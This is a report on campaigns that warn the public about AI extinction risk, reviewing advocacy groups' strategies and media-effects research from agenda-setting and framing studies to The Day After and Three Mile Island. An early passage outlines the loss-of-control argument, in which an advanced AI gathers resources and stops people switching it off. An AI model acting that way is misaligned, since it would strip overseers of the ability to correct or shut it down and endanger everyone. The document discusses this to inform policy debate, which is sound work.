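# Using mainstream media and familiar political issues to spread concern about advanced AI risk

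## Why do some people want ordinary citizens to worry about advanced AI?

Public outreach on AI risk means telling ordinary citizens about the dangers that some researchers and campaigners see in advanced AI, and trying to make them care enough to press their governments about it. The gravest danger is extinction risk, the possibility that advanced AI kills everyone or almost everyone. Campaigners spread the warning through legacy media (newspapers, magazines, broadcasters and cinema) and increasingly through independent online creators. Some also link it to present-day harms that critics attribute to AI, such as lost jobs, harm to children or loss of privacy. A small Dutch foundation began this work in 2021. Larger organisations followed from 2023, and by 2026 at least one had an advertising budget in the millions of dollars.

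The argument for extinction risk starts with several companies' attempts to build systems that outdo people at almost every mental task, which campaigners call superintelligence. Engineers train these systems instead of writing them line by line, so they cannot tell what a system will try to do just by reading its code. A system with almost any goal has reason to gather resources and to keep people from switching it off, because both would help it reach that goal. A system that plans better than people do might succeed at this. The result would be loss of control, meaning that people could no longer correct or switch off the AI systems they built. A system that needed the world's resources for its own purposes could then kill everyone without any malice towards them.

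Experts disagree about how likely advanced AI is to cause a catastrophe. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, wrote in its *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that rushing ahead "will very likely cause human extinction". Noah Wilson, an advocate of public outreach, cites a survey of 2,700 AI researchers in which most respondents put the chance of extinction or another catastrophe at 5 per cent or more. The head of the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) acknowledges in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026) that the computer scientist Yann LeCun and many economists reject the argument.

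### Why advocates started with experts

For years, people who believed this argument mostly discussed it with specialists. Before 2023, MIRI spent most of its time on technical research and on reaching people who might join in. If the problem is scientific, a few hundred able mathematicians and engineers matter more than a million newspaper readers. Officials were the other natural audience, because they write the rules and a few organisations could talk to them directly.

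Many advocates also preferred to avoid publicity. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026), they feared it would start a race to build what they wanted to prevent. This fear had some basis, since the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence* spread the warning widely but also helped inspire the founding of OpenAI.

Otto Barten (2021), in *Introducing the Existential Risk Observatory*, listed other side effects that people in the field might fear, including panic, depression, passivity and politicisation. His team had read social-media responses to earlier articles on extinction in publications such as The Guardian and The Economist, and found little of this. Such a check can detect panic but would probably miss politicisation, which can take years and appears in the positions that parties and their voters take.

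### Why some turned to the public

MIRI turned toward public outreach in 2023 because it had lost most of its hope that technical research would succeed in time and had found the public more receptive than it expected. That March, its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky called for a worldwide halt in a TIME article that was the magazine's most visited page for a week. One colleague at MIRI disagreed with the change, arguing in a footnote to its announcement that giving regulators and company decision-makers stronger technical evidence would do more good than making philosophical arguments to the public.

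Elected politicians want to please voters, so rules on AI become more likely as more voters ask for them. In *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, Rob Wiblin (2026) argues that the United States government could stop the race to superintelligence with little difficulty if it made doing so its first priority. Only a few thousand people know how to pursue superintelligence, and they need tens of billions of dollars' worth of machines, which come from a handful of factories and sit in enormous buildings at known locations. In Wiblin's view, the issue does not yet have that priority. Large majorities already think that AI is advancing dangerously fast, but the issue is not yet very important to them.

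Political scientists use the term "salience" for how high people rank an issue among the problems that matter to them. Someone can tell a pollster that AI frightens them and then vote based on the price of groceries. The kind of outreach Wiblin wants would make AI a higher priority for most people without changing their opinion of it.

One way to spread concern about advanced AI is agenda-setting, the process by which an issue comes to seem important because newspapers, broadcasters and politicians keep returning to it. The head of CeSIA draws on research by Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw to argue that an issue must appear many times, in several channels and from several voices, before it becomes a priority. On this view, funders are wrong to reject a project because someone else has already delivered the same message.

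Few people have time to study AI for themselves, so they look to politicians, commentators and experts they trust for signals about what to think. These signals are called elite cues. Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing critic of billionaires, met Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, in February 2026. If Sanders warns his supporters about superintelligence, he gives them a cue to worry about it, but his opponents may take the warning as a cue not to.

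A frame is a way of presenting an issue that identifies what kind of problem it is and who is to blame. In Doña Ana County, New Mexico, flyers presented a $165 billion data centre as a source of investment and well-paid careers. Opponents of such projects talk about water, electricity bills and distant shareholders. An advocate worried about extinction could present the same building as part of a reckless race. The facts about the building are the same in each case, but the frame affects whom people blame, if anyone.

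Venture capitalists and AI executives are also trying to influence politicians. They back Leading the Future, a network of political action committees that claims to have raised $140 million. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that the AI safety cause will never match the industry's money and influence unless it allies itself with organised groups of voters.

### Ruthenis's case and the replies

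Thane Ruthenis made the most discussed case for leaving the old audiences behind in *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better* (2025). Ruthenis, who writes on LessWrong, a forum where much of the AI safety community debates ideas, first distinguished persuasion from framing. Persuasion tries to change what someone believes. It works best on people who know little about the subject, and best the first time, because a failed attempt leaves the listener better prepared to resist the next. Framing changes how much weight someone gives to beliefs they already hold, and it works better on people who know the subject well.

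Ruthenis then argued that there was roughly no value in trying further to persuade the groups that advocates had already addressed. He thought machine-learning researchers had made up their minds and would not be moved by another alarming paper. The relevant parts of the American government answered to Elon Musk and J. D. Vance, whose views he took to be fixed. In his view, internet users interested in AI had made the question part of older arguments about China, open-source software or free speech.

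The general public was far larger, and most of it had never heard the argument. By his account, most people took AI to be a chatbot and assumed that engineers had written and understood every line of it. When somebody corrected them, they tended to react with appropriate concern. They already distrusted large companies, and they had just followed the news about an asteroid with a 3 per cent chance of striking the Earth in 2032, so they could understand a small probability of disaster.

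Wilson offers a little evidence for this optimism. He gave 100 Americans one of four short texts on AI risk, and after about three minutes' reading, 79 per cent said they were more concerned. But the participants rated their own change of mind, 20 of them were his friends and family, and there was no comparison group.

Ruthenis had no worked-out plan for reaching the public. He suggested using comedians, newspapers, podcasts with a broad audience, and a 2028 presidential candidate running to raise the subject rather than to win. He also proposed asking who would control a superintelligence if anyone could. The question is clever because it can worry people who distrust whoever would be in charge of the machines, even if they don't believe the machines will escape control.

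He was more critical of PauseAI, a group that holds street protests for a halt to AI development. He argued that protests grow when they show silent sympathisers how many others agree with them. The cause had so few sympathisers, he thought, that early protests would only lead the public to associate it with a fringe.

A PauseAI organiser replied that small protests are the only way to get large ones. Others said that the campaign against SOPA, an American internet copyright bill, and the demonstrations against a new railway station in Stuttgart seemed to have become large without months of small rallies first. Somebody answered that the Stuttgart protesters could draw on decades of environmental organising. The organiser said attendance in San Francisco was steady at 25 to 40 and admitted that no good dataset exists, which left the dispute unresolved. A volunteer who had handed out flyers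 estimated that between a quarter and a half of passers-by were open to talk of extinction, while most of the others listened more closely to talk of unemployment, military uses of AI or faked videos.

Other replies came from people already doing public outreach. The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory agreed about the public but thought Ruthenis was too pessimistic about the internet, where long interviews on the subject had drawn millions of views. His group's research suggested that having a leading AI professor speak in a trusted outlet works best. CeSIA's founder reported working with nine French YouTubers. One of their videos passed 3.5 million views in a month, though view counts are weak evidence of whether anyone changed their mind.

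In the most awkward reply, a commenter said that many office workers' bosses made them use AI tools that did not work, then blamed them for the failures. These workers dislike AI intensely, but they also think it is a scam, so a campaigner who warns them about its fast-growing powers sounds just like the boss. If that is right, hostility to AI is a poorer starting point for the extinction argument than it looks.

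Ruthenis's claim that experts and officials were a lost cause has held up badly. One respondent pointed out that researchers revise their views all the time. According to the head of CeSIA, 40 sitting members of Congress had publicly discussed loss of control or AI of human-level generality by July 2026, up from a handful in early 2023. He also estimated that at least a third of the policymakers he had met in international forums did not know that serious people see a big problem. Nobody had put the argument to those officials, so they had not rejected it. There is still a case for addressing the public, but alongside work with officials rather than in place of it.

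### The direct message and the linked message

Advocates who agree that the public matters still disagree about what to tell it. A direct message says that advanced AI could cause human extinction. For example, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which the heads of several AI companies signed in 2023, says, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". A linked message starts with a familiar concern and connects it to the danger of advanced AI. An invented example is "The company that wants a data centre behind your child's school is also building machines it may not be able to control."

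In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI defends stating the danger directly. Lawmakers tend to compromise, and MIRI expects them to weaken any bill until it is useless unless they understand that their own children's lives are at stake. It adds that many other organisations already offer a softer message, and that audiences can tell when someone is trying to manage their reactions.

In *The spectre haunting the AI safety community* (2026), Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI, a British campaign group, divides the work into attention, information, persuasion and action. He thinks persuasion is the easiest of the four, since nearly everyone wants to stay alive, and that the problem is that people have not heard about the risk. ControlAI had briefed more than 150 British lawmakers, and 112 had backed its campaign. A critic replied that only 35 of the 112 were members of the House of Commons, which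 has 650, and doubted that any of them ranked the issue among their top five. The lawmakers' support still suggests that advisers were wrong to tell ControlAI that politicians would not listen to talk of extinction. It is weaker evidence about the public, who do not get a personal briefing.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that years of talk about extinction have not produced a lasting movement. They say this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and see no connection between extinction and their own lives. John Sherman, a former television producer who now campaigns on AI risk, told Transformer that extinction is his main concern but that "we have to take side roads to get to the destination". McCoy calls the issues of jobs, surveillance, children and data centres symptoms of a disease, which he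 identifies as a set of investors and executives who answer to nobody.

A technology founder makes a similar case in *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), comparing a protest with a petition. PauseAI's largest protest, in London in February 2026, drew around 300 people. A petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures and ended the project. The comparison favours the petition, because signing takes a minute and the signers had a local decision they could win.

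The commentator Anton Leicht objects that a movement built on everybody's complaints will end up dropping extinction, the one concern it was meant to address. Another critic warned in an earlier post, *AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative*, that rules passed for other reasons could make it harder to prevent extinction later. Much depends on whether people who join because of their electricity bill go on to worry about extinction. Message tests, which compare how people respond to different wordings or themes, can answer part of that question.

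### The main groups

Seven organisations come up repeatedly in this debate, and they address the public in different ways.

- The Existential Risk Observatory places articles in established newspapers and magazines, which Otto Barten chose over social media because they leave room for a careful message and lend it credibility. It also runs surveys to measure awareness, and Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* (2026) gives its latest American figure.
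- The Future of Life Institute runs national advertising. Hardin (2026), in *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign*, announced up to $8 million for "Protect What's Human", which began in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina and seeks out people who already feel AI's effects.
- The Center for AI Safety gathers expert signatures under short statements, so that journalists and officials can see how many specialists share the worry.
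- MIRI uses opinion pieces, interviews and books, including *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and leaves protests to others.
- PauseAI organises protests and hands out flyers in the street.
- ControlAI buys advertisements and briefs lawmakers. It also works with online video creators, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported, and Amadori describes the volunteer groups it is setting up around the United States.
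- The Seismic Foundation surveys the public to find out which concerns move which people. Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) identifies five groups that it considers ready for civic action.

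## How do people form opinions about a technology they know little about?

In December 2006, researchers from Yale Law School and several other institutions asked 1,500 Americans about nanotechnology, the engineering of materials far too small to see. Four out of five had heard little or nothing about it, yet 89 per cent had an opinion on whether its benefits outweighed its risks (Kahan and Rejeski, *Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication*, 2009). Most of them knew too little about the technology to base their opinions on facts. They may have relied on news coverage, the wording of the question, people they trusted, or a general feeling about new technology. Researchers have tested each of these influences, mostly on topics unrelated to AI.

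### Agenda-setting

Campaigners who want the same warning to appear in many outlets are relying on agenda-setting. Its best-known early test took place in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 presidential campaign. For *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*, McCombs and Shaw interviewed 100 voters who had not firmly decided whom to support and asked them what the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were saying. They also measured how much attention nine newspapers, magazines and television networks gave to each issue. The voters' priorities matched the coverage almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.967 for prominent stories and 0.979 for minor ones, where 1 is a perfect match.

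McCombs and Shaw acknowledged that these correlations did not prove that the media had set the agenda. They compared totals for a handful of issues, so they could not tell whether individual voters worried about the issues they had read about. They also could not tell whether the coverage or the concern came first. Editors may print more about crime because readers are already afraid of it, and a war will increase both news coverage and public concern.

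They also tested whether the concerns of voters who leaned towards one candidate were closer to the news as a whole or to news about their own side. The news as a whole was the better match in 18 of 24 comparisons. This suggests that a warning can become one of people's concerns without coming from their own party. But voters in 1968 shared a few newspapers and networks, and people who choose their own podcasts and video channels may be harder to reach this way.

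Researchers can test whether news coverage causes concern about an issue by changing the news people see. In *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News Programs*, Iyengar, Peters and Kinder (1982) showed paid volunteers from New Haven, Connecticut, a newscast on each of four consecutive days. The volunteers believed they were watching a recording of the previous evening's news, but the researchers had inserted older stories. In the first experiment, 13 people saw 18 minutes of stories about weaknesses in American defence, and 15 others saw none. The first group ranked defence sixth out of eight national problems before the broadcasts and second a day after the last one. The other group's ranking of defence stayed about the same.

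A second experiment, with 14 or 15 people in each group, gave similar results. Defence rose from sixth to fourth among people who saw stories about it, and pollution rose from fifth to second. Stories about inflation had no effect, probably because viewers had already rated it 18.5 out of 20 on average. An issue that starts near the bottom, as AI does, has far more room to rise. Iyengar and Kinder later ran more experiments of this kind for their book *News That Matters* (1987).

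The groups were tiny, and the viewers rated a list of problems that the researchers had written. People can rate a listed problem as more important than before and still not think of it unprompted. This matters for AI because a pollster who asks "How worried are you about AI?" brings the subject to mind, which is part of what a campaigner is trying to do.

Iyengar and colleagues also found that viewers judged the president's performance more by the problems they had seen on the news, an effect the researchers called priming. If news about AI has the same effect, it could matter to politicians even if it changes nobody's opinion of AI, because voters would judge them more by how they handle AI.

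### Framing

In the most famous framing experiment, reported in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to imagine a disease that would probably kill 600 Americans and to choose between two programmes for fighting it. Of the 152 students who read one version of the question, 72 per cent chose to save 200 people for certain. The other 28 per cent chose a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody.

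Another 155 students read about the same programmes, described in terms of deaths. Only 22 per cent chose the programme under which 400 people would die, while 78 per cent chose the one with a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would.

Both versions offer the same choice, because if 200 of the 600 people survive, 400 die. The gamble also saves 200 people on average, since a third of 600 is 200. Yet most students chose the certain outcome in the first version and the gamble in the second.

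Tversky and Kahneman explained this with prospect theory. People judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some starting point, and each additional life gained or lost counts for a little less than the one before. Saving 600 people therefore feels less than three times as good as saving 200, so a one-in-three chance of saving 600 seems worse than saving 200 for certain.

When the outcomes are described as deaths, the same reasoning favours the gamble. Losing 600 people feels less than one and a half times as bad as losing 400, so a two-in-three chance of 600 deaths seems less bad than 400 certain ones. People also treat middling and high probabilities as smaller than they are, which makes the chance of saving everyone less attractive and the chance of losing everyone less frightening.

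People give small probabilities more weight than they should, according to Tversky and Kahneman, although their theory is vague about probabilities very close to zero. A campaigner who quotes a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe may benefit from this, but listeners might either exaggerate or ignore a one-in-a-million chance.

The disease experiment has held up fairly well. Richard Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, repeated it with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples. The effect was in the same direction but about half as large.

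Political frames are usually looser than this. *Framing and Deliberation* (Druckman and Nelson, 2003) describes them as stressing only some of the considerations that bear on an issue. For example, one speaker may call a hate group's rally a matter of free speech and another may call it a danger to public safety. Both considerations are real, so a listener moved by either has not made an arithmetic mistake, whereas the students arguably had.

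Kahan and Rejeski describe an experiment on how framing affects opinions of nanotechnology. All the participants read the same balanced information, but the researchers drew attention to different uses of the technology. When they stressed consumer goods, people who admire free markets saw more benefit, and people who distrust commerce saw more risk. The pattern reversed when they stressed pollution monitoring.

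The researchers had hoped to find a frame that would please everybody, so they also tried describing firms that would make money by selling devices to clean up the environment, but this did not bring the two sides together. Some participants read that nanotechnology could protect them from frightening things, such as arsenic in groundwater or an attack with biological weapons, and, strangely, they came to see nanotechnology itself as more dangerous. Kahan and Rejeski think fear of the problem spread to the remedy.

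If fear spreads this easily, linking AI to something that already frightens people may well make them more afraid of AI. But the researchers were trying to reassure people and got the opposite result, which suggests that the effect of a frame is hard to predict.

Participants in many framing experiments see only one frame, but in politics people usually hear opposing ones. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), Dennis Chong and James Druckman gave people different combinations of arguments about limits on urban growth and about a hate group's rally, which other people had already rated for strength. Two opposing arguments of equal strength roughly cancelled each other out. When a strong argument met a weak one, opinion moved toward the strong one, and repeating the weak one did little to change that. A weak argument could even move people toward the opposite view.

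Repeating the same warning everywhere may persuade people that AI is an important subject, but they can believe that and still side with the AI companies. Opponents of AI regulation have arguments that many people find strong, such as those about new medicines, jobs and competition with China. A message test that leaves these arguments out doesn't show how well a frame would do against them.

Conversation can also weaken a frame. Druckman and Nelson had people read articles about campaign finance reform and then discuss the subject in small groups. The articles' frames lost their effect on people who talked with readers of a different version, but not on people whose whole group had read the same one. A message may therefore last longer among people who mostly talk to others who heard the same version.

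### Elite cues

In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), John Zaller argued that people who pay little attention to politics miss most of what political elites say, while those who pay close attention hear it but tend to reject whatever conflicts with their existing loyalties and values. People then answer survey questions with whatever comes to mind from the messages they have accepted.

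Zaller's model explains a pattern in American opinion about the Vietnam War. In the mid-1960s, when most leaders supported the war, the Americans who followed politics most closely were the most likely to support it, whether they were liberal or conservative. By 1970 leaders had split over the war, and attentive liberals and conservatives had moved apart. Surveys cannot fully separate the effect of what leaders said from the effect of events in the war, since attentive people knew more about both.

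Bolsen, Druckman and Cook (2014), in *The Influence of Partisan Motivated Reasoning on Public Opinion*, told people which party supported an energy law and then asked what they thought of it. A party's endorsement can lead its followers to support a policy they would otherwise oppose. The effect was weaker when the researchers urged participants to form an accurate opinion or told them that some politicians in each party supported the law.

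People also take cues from experts, whom they judge partly by their values. In another of the nanotechnology experiments, researchers attributed arguments to invented policy experts who seemed to hold particular values. Participants tended to agree with the expert whose values resembled their own and reject the one whose values differed, whichever side each expert took. But when people saw experts like themselves on both sides, the opinions of participants with different values moved closer together.

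A campaign that wants broad support has reason to vary who speaks for it as well as what they say. If most of the experts who sign a statement seem to come from one political camp, people in the other camp may conclude that the concern isn't meant for them.

### Dread and unfamiliarity

Some dangers frighten people more than their death tolls would suggest. Paul Slovic (1987), in *Perception of Risk*, reported that a group of students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, each ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies. Experts on risk ranked it 20th. The experts' answers followed the number of deaths each activity caused in a year, while the other groups also responded to other factors.

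Slovic used people's ratings of many hazards to identify two main dimensions in how they perceive risk. The first, dread, covers hazards that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and unfairly distributed. The second covers hazards that are new, invisible, poorly understood or slow to cause harm. Dread was more important. The more dread a hazard inspired, the riskier people thought it was, and the more they wanted the government to regulate it strictly.

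By Slovic's criteria, extinction through a loss of control over AI should be among the most frightening dangers. It would be catastrophic and uncontrollable by definition, and nobody has seen it happen. This may help explain why campaigners find that people respond when someone raises the subject. But Slovic's participants were rating hazards that researchers had put in front of them, so their answers show how bad a danger seems when people think about it, which may have little to do with how often they think about it.

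Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) applied Slovic's approach to AI in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*. They wrote 71 short scenarios, from AI creating many jobs to AI regarding humans as a threat, and asked 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts to each rate a random 15 for likelihood, risk, benefit and overall value. Compared with the public, the experts thought the scenarios were more likely, less risky and more beneficial, and they gave risk less weight relative to benefit when judging overall value.

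The public seems to be more afraid of AI than specialists are, as happened with nuclear technology. This is awkward for campaigners who rely on experts' authority. They can truthfully say that many eminent researchers fear human extinction, but a typical academic expert may well be less worried about AI in general than the people the campaigners are trying to alarm.

Brauner and colleagues also note that researchers have regularly found that people tend to see useful technologies as safe and risky ones as useless. But a powerful technology can be both useful and dangerous, and the argument for extinction risk depends on AI being both. Someone whose chatbot helps with the children's homework may resist the idea that its successors could kill them, while people who think AI is useless may call it risky but doubt that it could ever be powerful enough to take over.

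### Do facts help?

In *Framing, Motivated Reasoning, and Opinions About Emergent Technologies* (2011), James Druckman and Toby Bolsen tested whether more information improves people's opinions about technologies they know little about. Their examples were genetically modified food and carbon nanotubes, tiny cylinders of carbon with possible uses in solar power. Some participants read an argument that cited a scientific finding, for example that nanotubes could make solar cells more efficient. Others read a similar argument without the finding, for example that the most important thing about nanotubes is how they will affect the cost of energy.

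Adding facts to arguments made them only slightly more persuasive. Facts influenced opinions no more than things like people's existing values did. Once people had formed a clear opinion, they interpreted new information to fit it. Whoever reaches people first therefore has an advantage, which is one reason for campaigners to act quickly.

A similar test in the 2006 nanotechnology survey examined the familiarity hypothesis, that people will like a technology more as they learn about it. Polls seemed to support this. Among respondents who had heard at least "some" about nanotechnology, 80 per cent or more thought its benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 47 per cent of those who had heard little or nothing. To see whether knowledge caused the approval, the researchers had a further 350 people read two paragraphs before giving their views. One listed possible benefits, such as stronger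 materials, stain-resistant clothing and new treatments for disease. The other listed possible dangers, such as harm from inhaling the particles and invisible devices for spying on people.

In *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009), Kahan and colleagues found no support for the familiarity hypothesis, the idea that people come to favour a technology as they learn more about it. Reading paragraphs about nanotechnology made little difference on average. Of those who read them, 57 per cent thought the benefits greater and 38 per cent the risks, compared with 53 and 36 per cent of those who had not. The researchers concluded that people who already liked technology had been more likely to choose to read about nanotechnology.

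People's views had diverged according to their values, which the average did not show. The researchers scored each person's view from one to four, with higher scores for seeing more benefit. They then compared individualists, who want markets and private initiative left alone, with communitarians, who put more weight on the common good.

| Group | Average score without the paragraphs | Average score with the paragraphs |
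|---|---|---|
| Individualists | 2.62 | 2.73 |
| Communitarians | 2.70 | 2.54 |
| Conservatives | 2.66 | 2.71 |
| Liberals | 2.78 | 2.62 |

Before reading anything about nanotechnology, communitarians and liberals were slightly more favorable to it than individualists and conservatives were. After reading two paragraphs about it, they were slightly more worried than those groups. Kahan and Rejeski think this is because people who distrust big business readily believe its products are dangerous, while people who admire business suspect that talk of danger is an excuse for regulation.

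The result does not prove that information polarises people, though it is often cited as proof. The changes were small, between 0.05 and 0.16 on a four-point scale, and came from a group of only 350. Reading two paragraphs is also very different from living with a technology for years. Still, the experiment suggests that the facts about AI may not move everybody in the same direction.

It is less clear how far that warning applies to extinction risk, which threatens people whatever they think of markets. Nanotechnology posed no such obvious threat to life. But the usual proposal for reducing extinction risk is strict government control of a large industry, which individualists dislike.

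People's reactions can change, however. In *Counteracting the Politicization of Science* (2015), Bolsen and Druckman used nationally representative samples to study opinions about nanotubes and fracking. They found that warning people that politicians might exploit the science reduced the effect of later politicization on their opinions. The warning also led people to pay more attention to what scientists agreed on. A warning like this has to come before the subject becomes political.

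### How long do the effects last, and do they occur outside the laboratory?

Most of these experiments measured opinions within minutes or days. In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Chong and Druckman followed people for longer and found that opposing messages still cancelled out when they arrived together. When days or weeks separated the messages, most people gave more weight to the latest one, because the effect of the earlier one had faded. But people who had thought carefully about the first message tended to stick with it.

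In *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (2011), Alan Gerber and colleagues found the same fading in a real election. The Texas governor's campaign let them choose at random when and how heavily to advertise in different parts of the state. The advertisements strongly affected how people intended to vote, but the effect soon wore off. An organisation that spends its whole budget in one month may therefore find that little of the effect remains a few months later.

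Laboratory studies probably exaggerate the effect of a single message, because participants have to look at it. At home they can change the channel or never see it. Iyengar and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by letting participants chat during the news, and noticed that the participants paid only occasional attention. The researchers also pointed to evidence that, over two decades, public concern about civil rights, Vietnam, crime and inflation rose and fell with national coverage.

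Gary King, Benjamin Schneer and Ariel White provide the best evidence from real news in *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas* (2017). They persuaded 48 American news outlets, most of them small, to publish articles on agreed subjects in randomly chosen weeks. A few outlets at a time covered a subject such as immigration or climate. Over the week, the articles increased Twitter posts about that subject by roughly 63 per cent of a normal day's total.

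A handful of small outlets can get people across the country discussing a topic, at least for a few days. It is unclear whether this makes people care more about it, because those who post about politics are unusual and the researchers did not ask anyone to rank the country's problems.

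## What happened when earlier dangers were put before the public?

On 20 November 1983, about 100 million Americans watched nuclear missiles destroy Kansas City in *The Day After*, an ABC television film. Trippenbach and colleagues include it in a list of films that raised the salience of an issue and mobilised the public. Its effect is unusually easy to study because researchers knew the broadcast date weeks ahead and could question people before and after. Researchers can't test the campaigns about nuclear power, genetically modified food and climate change as neatly, but those campaigns lasted for years and show what happened to public concern over a longer time.

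### The Day After

Brandon Stoddard, who ran ABC's film division, got the idea for *The Day After* from *The China Syndrome*, a 1979 thriller about an accident at a nuclear power station. *'Remember! It's Only a Movie!'* (Overpeck, 2012) reports that the makers called their film apolitical. It follows farmers, a doctor and an airman in Kansas and Missouri through a nuclear war, and none of them expresses a view on nuclear weapons. The Defense Department wanted the script to blame the Soviet Union for the war, so the makers went ahead without its help. They also cut a reference to the American missiles then on their way to Europe.

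Activists outside the network used the ABC film to promote a political cause. The nuclear freeze movement, which wanted both superpowers to stop adding to their arsenals, got early copies and organised viewing parties. One activist boasted that ABC was doing "a $7 million advertising job for our issue". Members of Physicians for Social Responsibility appeared on more than 150 television programmes around the time of the broadcast. The organisers wanted to look like families and neighbours, and one suggested using the American flag.

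The Reagan administration had its own interpretation ready. Straight after the film, Secretary of State George Shultz appeared on ABC, agreed that nuclear war was unacceptable, and said this was why the United States kept nuclear weapons.

Adams (1984), in *Before and After "The Day After"*, reported telephone interviews with 510 people just before the broadcast and 418 others later the same evening. Support for a mutual freeze and opinions about how likely or how terrible a nuclear war would be did not change. The one significant change, which helped Reagan, was a rise from 47 to 58 per cent in the share who would not say whether he or his rival Walter Mondale was more likely to preside over a nuclear war. Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and After The Day After*, called this a rally round the flag. That seems a strong term for people declining to choose, and some of them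 may have just heard Secretary of State George Shultz speak.

Fiske (1986), in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, reviewed more than a dozen studies, and none found any effect on what people wanted the government to do. Some were done months later, so they could detect a slow change of mind that interviews on the same night would miss. One reason is that 77 per cent of Americans already supported a mutual freeze, so support had little room to grow.

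Nelson and Slem (1984), in *Attitudes about Arms Control and Effects of "The Day After"*, surveyed 370 students eight days before the film and again ten days after it. Students who watched it became more anxious about nuclear war and more convinced of the harm it would do, but their attitude to arms control stayed the same. That attitude also depended on what they thought the Soviet Union wanted and whether they believed America needed more weapons than its rival, neither of which the film addressed. Someone can dread nuclear war and still think more missiles are the best way to prevent it. Similarly, a person newly frightened of superintelligence might decide that America had better build it before China does.

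*The Day After* did make people think more about nuclear war. For *Fallout From The Day After* (1989), Schofield and Pavelchak surveyed households two weeks before the film aired and again afterwards. Even people who had not watched thought about the subject more, so the publicity probably caused much of the increase. Fiske reports that this effect faded after several weeks.

Still, the film may not have moved nuclear war up people's ranking of problems, even briefly. *Dramatic Television and Agenda Setting* (Miller and Quarles, 1984) surveyed 92 adults in Knoxville, Tennessee, before the film and 232 after it. Watching it made people more likely to name a nuclear issue as a main concern. But when asked to compare nuclear war with inflation, unemployment, crime and military involvement abroad, viewers rated it no more important than non-viewers did. The sample was small and came from one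 city, so the survey could have missed a modest change.

Schofield and Pavelchak also found that after watching the film, people felt less able to do anything about nuclear war and had less wish to survive one, but more of them said they intended to act. Some rang antinuclear groups, though Fiske says they mostly wanted information. Fiske found that activists differed from other people mainly in how often they thought about nuclear war and in believing that they could help prevent it. The film made people think about nuclear war more often but, on Schofield and Pavelchak's evidence, weakened their belief that they could help prevent it. One group had hoped to advertise a telephone line during the broadcast, but ABC refused to show the advertisement then or for 48 hours afterwards.

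The best argument that the film mattered is that it may have influenced Reagan. Craig (2023), in *The Day After*, credits it with helping to change his policy towards the Soviet Union. Reagan saw it at Camp David a month before it aired and wrote in his diary that it "left me greatly depressed". Four years later he signed a treaty that abolished a class of missiles. Overpeck, however, sees no immediate effect on his foreign policy. Reagan still sent missiles to Europe, and the film made him want to speed up research into defences against a Soviet attack. Even if Craig is right, the film influenced policy through a president's private screening, which is closer to lobbying than to public outreach.

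The public had been frightened well before it was shown. According to a master's thesis by Powell, fear of an imminent nuclear war peaked in 1982, when hundreds of thousands of people marched in New York for disarmament.

### Nuclear power

William Gamson and Andre Modigliani's *Media Discourse and Public Opinion on Nuclear Power* (1989) sorts the ways American journalists, cartoonists and columnists had presented nuclear power since 1945 into "packages", each with a central idea and a set of familiar images. For two decades, the progress package had almost no competition. It presented the atom as the next great source of energy and opponents as people afraid of the future. *Three Mile Island and the Ultimate Indivisibility of the Atom* describes the "peaceful atom" as a kind of sedative against fear of the bomb. When a reactor near Detroit partly melted in 1966, it received little attention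 because journalists had no other package for presenting the accident.

Campaigners offered other accounts of nuclear power in the 1970s. Environmental groups argued for solar power and energy saving. Ralph Nader and other consumer advocates promoted a package that Gamson and Modigliani called "public accountability", in which companies hid the dangers and officials were too close to the industry to stop them. In the "runaway" package, nuclear power was something people had made and could no longer control. In the debate about AI, the argument about loss of control resembles "runaway", and McCoy's complaint about executives who answer to nobody resembles "public accountability".

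In March 1979, less than two weeks after the film *The China Syndrome* opened, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. Nobody died, but *Time* put the reactor on its cover under the words "Nuclear Nightmare". According to Big Think's *Going Nuclear*, the press then reported bad management and faulty construction at other plants.

Resources' *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island* reviews more than forty polls from the following months. Before the accident, supporters of building more plants led opponents by 26 percentage points in the Harris poll. The lead then changed as follows:

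| When Harris asked | Lead for building more plants |
|---|---|
| Before the accident | 26 points |
| Shortly after it | 1 point |
| August 1979 | 19 points |
| October and November 1979, around the official inquiry's report | opponents ahead in two polls |
| January 1980 | 12 points |

Support recovered as the accident dropped out of the news and fell again when the inquiry brought it back. This fits a claim quoted in the Los Angeles Times (1994) that opposition to risky technologies rises and falls with the amount of reporting. After nine months, support had regained about half of what it had lost.

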